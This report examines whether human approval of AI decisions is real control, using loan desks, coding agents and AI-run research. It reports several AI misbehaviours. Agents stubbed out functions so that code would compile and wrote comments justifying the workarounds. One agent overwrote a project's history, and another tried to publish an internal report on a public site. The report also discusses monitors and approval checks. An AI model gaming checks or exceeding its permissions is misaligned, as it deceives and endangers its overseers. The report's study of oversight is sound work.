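# Human approval of AI decisions: when it is real control and when it is a formality

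## What does a person in the loop do, and when is approval only a formality?

When an AI decision requires human approval, a computer system proposes an action and a person has to agree before it takes effect. Banks use this arrangement for loans, hospitals for scans, and software companies for code changes. They nearly always do so because the system will sometimes be wrong, and someone should stop its errors before they do harm. A signature or mouse click is little evidence that the person approving the decisions does stop them.

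Suppose a shopkeeper applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan. A scoring system processes the application and the credit history, and the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to decline, a score and a few short reasons. She can press "accept" to follow the recommendation, or "override" and type a justification. She presses "accept", and the bank sends the shopkeeper a rejection letter.

Officially the officer made the decision, but she carried out only one of its stages. The bank's managers set the goal when they chose how much default risk to carry. Analysts planned the process by choosing which records to collect and how a file would move through the bank. The scoring system proposed an outcome, the officer chose whether to accept it, and the bank's software executed the decision by sending the letter. The remaining stage is verification, which means establishing whether an output is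 correct and does what the bank intended. Here it might mean opening the tax return to see whether the income figure comes from the right year. The bank's log records the officer's click, which is evidence that she made a choice, but it doesn't show whether anyone verified the output.

A system has a *human in the loop* when its output takes effect only after a person acts on it. An *approver* is a person whose role is to accept or refuse what a machine proposes. *Rubber-stamping* is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. An officer who studies 500 files can agree with the machine on all of them without rubber-stamping. An officer who would have accepted anything on the screen is rubber-stamping, even if the machine was right every time.

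The officer also has *formal authority*, the right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over what gets decided, and if she never opens a file, the people who built and tuned the scoring system have it. Economists have modelled when a sensible boss keeps formal authority but lets someone else have real authority.

### Levels of automation

Human control of a system is a matter of degree, though people often talk as though a system either has a human in the loop or does not. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels between full human control and full automation. It dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles, where an operator on the surface might steer a mechanical arm by hand or leave part of the job to a computer. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale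 was a reply to the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, and Sheridan answers that it was not intended to do so in the original report.

Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, gave a shorter version with nine levels. Set beside the loan desk, it looks like this:

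| Level | What the computer does | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The officer reads the file and decides |
| 2–4 | Suggests many options, ranks them, or recommends one | The screen lists possible terms, ranks them, or shows "decline" |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The letter goes out when the officer presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
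| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | The letter goes out and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the person | The officer has no part in it |

A person is *in the loop* at levels 2 to 5. At level 6 the person is *on the loop*, meaning that the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Level 7 arguably also counts as on the loop when the action can still be undone. At levels 8 and 9 the person is *out of the loop*. Many organisations mix levels, which is called *selective automation*. For example, a bank may let the machine decide small loans alone and send large ones to an officer.

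Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when nobody reviews a case. If an officer goes home sick, her pending applications stay undecided at level 5, but at level 6 they are decided without anyone having looked at them. A right of veto also gives a person control only if they have enough time to use it. Sheridan raised this problem about air traffic control, where designers wanted software to spot possible collisions and call in the controller. He questioned whether the controller would have time to drop an unrelated task, take in the situation, decide, and contact the aircraft. He wrote that people need time to work out what has gone wrong, in some cases much longer than designers expect.

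The scale records who has to act but not how well they do it, so a diligent officer and an idle one both sit at level 5. Shneiderman (2020) objected to using a single line, on which more automation has to mean less human control. He treated the two as separate dimensions and argued that designers should aim for high levels of both. A loan system that does all the arithmetic, and lets the officer change an assumption and see how the result changes, would have high levels of both. An "accept" button under a score that nobody can question combines a lot of automation with very little control, although the older scale puts it in the middle.

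The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how jobs of this second sort, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", had spread over the previous 15 years.

### Five roles around an AI agent

The scoring system makes one proposal per application. An *AI agent*, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, may take hundreds of steps on a single request, and its designers must decide which steps involve a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and describes how the same request would be handled under five user roles, with the same model and tools each time. The request is for help understanding the economic impact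 of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

As an *operator*, the user does the planning. She searches, reads and picks datasets, and the agent summarises a report or completes a line of code when she wants it to. As a *collaborator*, she edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis for herself, and can take over the agent's share at any time. As a *consultant*, she no longer does the work herself. The agent plans and executes, and asks for her preferences and expertise, and she can pause it and request changes. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone because of a login, a failure or a consequential action that needs her sign-off. As an *observer*, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

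The difference between a consultant and an approver matters most here, and Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of a final report. When the user is a consultant, the agent asks what she wants the report to achieve. When she is an approver, the agent chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. If she refuses, it offers other formats. She has a choice in both cases, but as an approver she chooses only among formats the agent proposes.

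Feng and colleagues list unsolved problems for the approver's role, including how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" and how the agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent misclassifies an action as routine, the approver never receives a request, so her diligence can't catch the mistake. They also warn that an agent with aims contrary to the user's might exploit her disengagement and gradually lead her to approve risky actions.

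Later, in discussing how AI companies test for dangerous capabilities, they compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval to do so. A test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, but they point out that the two carry similar risks if a simple approval is all the second one needs. An approver who always says yes becomes an observer, even if the software stays the same.

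The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles from Feng's scheme and calls for stricter governance as the user's role shrinks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, adopts the scheme's distinction between autonomy and capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if its makers require it to consult the user before every action. Role names can mean different things in different schemes, though. The compendium also reports a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the consultant is the AI, called in by a human when needed, whereas in Feng's scheme the consultant is the human.

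### Omission, commission and complacency

Even when the system does refer a case to a person, its output can still distort her judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. If an officer misses an altered payslip because the scoring system raised no fraud alert, she has made an error of omission. An error of commission occurs when she follows wrong advice, such as declining an applicant because the screen gives "income unverified" as a reason, when the verified income is on page three of the file.

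Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

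The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to a bank or a hospital. The comparison between students with and without the aid is still clean. Students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. Those who had it did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The harm came in the few cases where the aid was wrong, which are the cases a human check is meant to catch.

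*Automation complacency* is a related term for monitoring a machine less closely when it has usually worked well. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A loan officer with a queue of customers and a ringing phone is in roughly that position. The review also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

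Both terms can sound like an accusation of laziness. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that words such as "over-reliance" may misdescribe why people miss errors when they use computer support. An organisation that blames the reviewer's attitude will respond with training or a stricter procedure, which won't address all of the causes.

### Control without a hand on the button

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments had adopted the principle that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without much agreement on what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), starts from the observation that being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to affect one part of the system but not the morally important part. She may have too little information,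 or too few options, to do more than press a button when a light goes on. She may also misjudge what the system can do.

They propose two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a loan score based largely on the applicant's street could look accurate across most applicants but be wrong about the solvent shopkeeper whose neighbours had defaulted.

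The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to meet two tests. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will handle them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The condition fails because each person meets only one of the tests. The same gap can arise between a software vendor's engineers and the loan officers who use its system.

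On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves its individual actions, provided that the people who designed and deployed it meet the conditions. This fits poorly with a lot of policy. Other writers on weapons reject this view and insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, though they also doubt that existing military procedures ensure the understanding their account requires. The account also implies that having a person approve every step does not guarantee meaningful human control.

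Meeting their conditions for control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both. Deciding whose reasons are relevant, the bank's or the applicant's, also requires a moral argument separate from the theory.

In this report, *meaningful human control* means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks supervised although the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. It is a perspective article and has no data on how common such arrangements are, but it raises the practical question of how an organisation would find out that it had one.

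### Approval rate and catch rate

Most organisations already know their *approval rate*, the share of machine proposals that a reviewer accepts, whether the proposals are right or wrong. It is almost useless on its own, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 loan recommendations are wrong. Ana reads every file, finds all 30 errors and rejects them. Ben reads nothing and rejects 30 files at random to look conscientious. Carl accepts everything.

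| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Machine errors stopped | 30 | about 1 | 0 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | about 29 | 0 |
| Machine errors that go through | 0 | about 29 | 30 |

On average, Ben stops 30 × 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9, errors, and there is about a 40% chance that he stops none. A manager who sees only approval rates cannot tell Ben from Ana. She may well prefer Ben to Carl, although Carl at least does no harm to the 970 applicants whose recommendations were right.

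What separates the three is the *catch rate*, the share of the machine's wrong proposals that a reviewer stops or corrects: 100% for Ana, 3% on average for Ben, zero for Carl. Its companion is the *false override*, a reviewer's rejection or alteration of a machine output that was right. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides, then

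approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

Even with *e* known, that is one equation with two unknowns. Ana's values, *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, satisfy it, and so do Ben's, with *c* and *f* both at 0.03. If the machine's error rate is known from elsewhere, the approval rate does give a maximum for the share of errors a reviewer caught, but no minimum. A reviewer who accepts 99.5% of these 1,000 cases has rejected five, so she has caught at most five of the 30 errors, or 17%, and may have caught none.

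Kasneci and Kasneci also note that people may approve most outputs unchanged either because the model is good or because the review is a formality. The indicators they suggest include review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, and the rates at which reviewers override and escalate. As Ben's case shows, the override rate is useful only if someone has checked how many overrides were right. If his manager demanded more overrides, he could reject 100 files at random, which would stop about three errors and overturn about 97 good recommendations.

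Time per case is useful only for detecting when an officer approves files without reading them. If a file takes five minutes to read and she usually approves in twenty seconds, she is not reading it. If she takes six minutes, she may be reading it or doing something else.

The reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome. An officer could catch every error and still not help the applicants if her supervisor reversed each override or the letter went out before she opened the file. So a test of the check has to follow the rejected cases to see what the bank finally did with them.

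To measure a catch rate, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. A bank can re-examine a sample of real cases in depth, but at an error rate of 3% it would have to redo about 670 files to find 20 errors. It can also plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among real cases to measure or reward checking. With either method, the number of errors is usually small, so the estimates are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval, by the standard Wilson method, runs from about 5% to 36%. The bank would know that the check is poor, but not whether the reviewer catches one error in twenty or one in three. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 might miss nearly one error in six over the long run. With 30 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 11% and 21%.

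## What do people still do when AI agents carry out the work?

Software engineers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and their tools record each command and approval. That makes software the best place to see what people still do when agents carry out the work.

In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 a spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put its share at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

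These are companies' statements about themselves, and all three companies sell AI tools. A study in *Science* of Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, found that AI wrote about 29% of those from the United States and less elsewhere. Anthropic's share is therefore far from typical.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But every extra line is one more for the approver to check. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge.

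### One engineer and a million lines

Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript code. Sumner, who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, and he thinks three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

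He began by spending three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language. Claude wrote a guide from the discussion, and he read it. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before using it on the rest. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

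For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. When the agents ran commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, he had those commands banned. Later he asked for code that would compile (pass the language's automatic checks), and the agents made it compile by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, then wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

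The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 300 lines an hour, eight hours a day, one person would need about 420 working days to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, but he relied on Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, for most of it. He confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, tried some commands himself, and pressed the merge button.

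Sumner's approval was more than a formality, because his examination could have led him to refuse. He hadn't expected the experiment to work, and early in the full test runs 972 test files were failing, but he changed his mind as the results came in. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. Several came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a routine check. Zig ran it, but Rust removed the whole check from the version that users receive. The developers' own version worked, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19.

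Sumner is an employee praising his employer's unreleased model, but parts of his account can be checked independently. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's claim that the product already runs on the new code. Gergely's article for software engineers, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists what another team would need to repeat the result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The Bun rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The tests are probably the hardest of these to reproduce elsewhere, since few jobs outside software have a million automatic checks for whether a result is correct.

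### Planning, execution and interruption

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions on average in response to each user message, and sometimes over 100.

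Experts handed over more work per message than novices did. A novice's message set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. Expertise meant knowledge of the task at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which reconciliation rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without ever having written a program. Novices reached a verified success, such as a passing test, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for the levels from intermediate upwards. The researchers could not see what happened to the work afterwards, and an AI model made all of these classifications from the transcripts.

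People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or modifying files, unless the user turned this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users. In the previous section's terms, they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

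The rise in interruptions may be a sign of active monitoring, as Anthropic believes, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone has caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the person had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And someone who has turned off approvals has more occasion to interrupt, because the agent no longer stops before each action.

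Harder work also seems to get less supervision. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, 87% of tool calls (single uses of a software tool by the agent) on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

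### Other business functions

Other business functions use agents much less than software engineering does. In the same study, which covered late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of tool calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few percent. Counting tool calls exaggerates the gap somewhat, because programming involves many small repeated edits. The data also cover only one company's customers.

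The gap shows signs of narrowing. Anthropic reported in June that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on data analysis and written documents roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, from about 10% to 20%. Among users outside software, the fastest-growing occupations were management, sales and legal work. This growth partly reflects other professions taking up programming. For example, a lawyer in this data might be building a small program to flag missing clauses in contracts.

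Programmers' habits may not transfer well to other fields. An engineer can let an agent run and then see whether the program works. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which it suggests could slow the growth of trust. But if an employer is in a hurry, people in those fields might hand over the work anyway and verify less of it.

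### What users do with permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the software would stop asking most users to approve individual commands. According to the post, users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

As with the loan officers, the approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its other figures are more informative because they concern commands that never reached a person, which the approval rate leaves out. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as the Python interpreter, which is almost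 as permissive, because the agent can write a Python script to do the same things. At some point, 62% had either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

To find out what users caught, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. This is a seeded error, as described in the previous section, and the sample is large enough to give a fairly precise catch rate.

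The testers refused the command in 143 cases out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to put in their place, a *classifier* (an AI model that sorts commands into acceptable and unacceptable), blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

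| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone, because people stopped about one in 20 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past it. People might do better if they reviewed only rare, doubtful cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

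The human catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but careful testers may also have worked slowly and seen fewer prompts, leaving less careful testers to answer more of the later ones. Rest breaks would not have solved the problem, because testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands at the start of a session.

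### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and it had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. The same post reports that customers who adopted automated approval submitted about 25% more code changes. The experiment is still useful evidence because it was controlled and its counts are published, but nobody outside the company has repeated it, and the company chose which commands to plant.

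The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer about to wipe her own company's database has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Experienced people working on systems they care about would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

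In a second comparison, Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Part of the objection about the testers doesn't apply here, because these were real projects. But users had chosen their own approval mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did, and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

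Doing better than tired users is a low standard for a safety check. The classifier still let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, or 116 in total. Testers let through 86%, nearly eight times the classifier's rate. If dangerous commands are equally common under both arrangements, and automated approval leads people to run eight times as many commands, about the same number of dangerous commands will get through. The company advertises longer unattended runs as a benefit.

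Real mistakes can also be harder to recognise than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the long-run figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The user is best placed to judge whether those words covered that action, because it depends on what they meant.

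The same post reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls. It also says that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic said it would extend automated approval the following week, making it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The software would allow safe actions and block risky ones while Claude looked for another way to do the task. Anthropic says the August data apply specifically to Claude Code, so the experiment supports replacing a weak human check on programming commands, but it doesn't give a catch rate for people or the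 classifier on work such as sending emails or editing a company's accounts.

### Defects that pass the tests

Besides answering permission prompts about individual actions, a person must decide whether to accept the finished work, which can be wrong even if the agent never ran a dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this second decision with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, whose first attempt at each task was correct, visibly broken, or silently defective. Silently defective work passed the automatic checks but violated one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

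The programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The share of defects they resolved ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% figure describes this set of problems rather than programmers in general. Beginners resolved about 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, made no detectable difference.

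In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but many of them only re-ran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without specifying what to look for. In one task, which was to add up a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Re-running the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in the agent's work. In five of those 35, they didn't understand what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

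Activity on the screen was a poor guide to this kind of care, so an employer who monitored keystrokes might mistake the best reviewers for idle workers. When people resolved a defect, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes when they didn't, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after the agent visibly failed. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants resolved 12 of 24, or 50%. When a correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11, or 9%. One success seems to have been enough to restore their trust. But the second group contained only six people, and across the whole experiment participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it needs repeating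 with more people. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out, though practice may account for some of that increase.

### Commands, plans and results

Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for commands, but this doesn't show that they read plans properly and approve everything else without reading it. Plans may be wrong more often, or wrong in ways that matter to the user. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one, so some of the rejections were probably changes of mind. And those who ask for a plan may be more careful people. To find out whether users are better at catching bad plans than bad commands, researchers would have to plant both and count how many of each users catch.

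Even so, there are good reasons to think a user's attention is more useful when given to a plan than to permission prompts. Suppose an agent's plan includes deleting an old table of customers and building a new one. The user may know that the accounts department still relies on the old table. The agent doesn't have that information, but she can use it to refuse the step. If the same step reaches her as a permission prompt, she sees a line of code and has to work out what it deletes and on which computer before she can use what she knows. By then she may have seen 50 other prompts. At six seconds each, those would have taken five minutes, enough time to read a fairly detailed plan.

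Other evidence supports this. Users already make most of the planning decisions, and those who know the task better tend to succeed more. Sumner spent his time on the translation guide and his agents' instructions, where one correction could affect hundreds of files, while correcting the Rust by hand would have fixed only one line at a time.

Even with a good plan, an agent can take an unsafe step. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A person reviewing the plan could not have caught this, because Claude improvised after the upload failed. An automated check, or a limit on what the agent can reach, guards against such improvisation better than a person clicking through prompts, but a person should still review a command that could bring down a system customers depend on.

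A good plan also doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the billing task, the agent's plan could have included subtracting refunds while its code ignored them. To find the error, someone would have had to think of entering a refund.

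## What is left for scientists when AI proposes, tests and writes up?

The billing program in the previous section came with written requirements, so somebody could test it against them. A research project usually has no such requirements. Nobody knows the answer yet, and much of the work is deciding what would count as one. AI systems now contribute to every stage of research, from picking a question to reviewing the finished paper. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and AI research.

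### Choosing the question

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So somebody has to turn a vague question into a well-defined task before the system can start. People at the company also still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

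OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by stage of research. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI counted tokens (fragments of text), and an agent can propose a new direction in 50 words and then write 5,000 lines of code to test it. OpenAI measured human help more directly and found that someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

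Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find the problem, decide what work was needed, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

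The word "leads" overstates Claude's role, since a person still writes the prompt. Work could also be rated level 4 whether the supervisor reads all of it or none. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

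According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, and about 50 of those went to people. The monitoring system therefore sent people between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. The researchers who launched the agents may have read more, but the figures don't cover that.

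The one outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Staff said research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, they put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

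Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

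People may already be losing their advantage in choosing what to do next within a project. In Anthropic figures reported by the news site gentic.news, the best model's choice of next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The site lists choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end as the remaining human strengths.

### Hypotheses and experiments

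In the most careful independent test so far, the AI agents' main problem was dead ends. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

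The agents proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own first ideas. They also did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

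The agents were much worse at judging whether they had tested an idea fairly. They tested hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the hypotheses when the first results were disappointing. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budgets for model use unspent.

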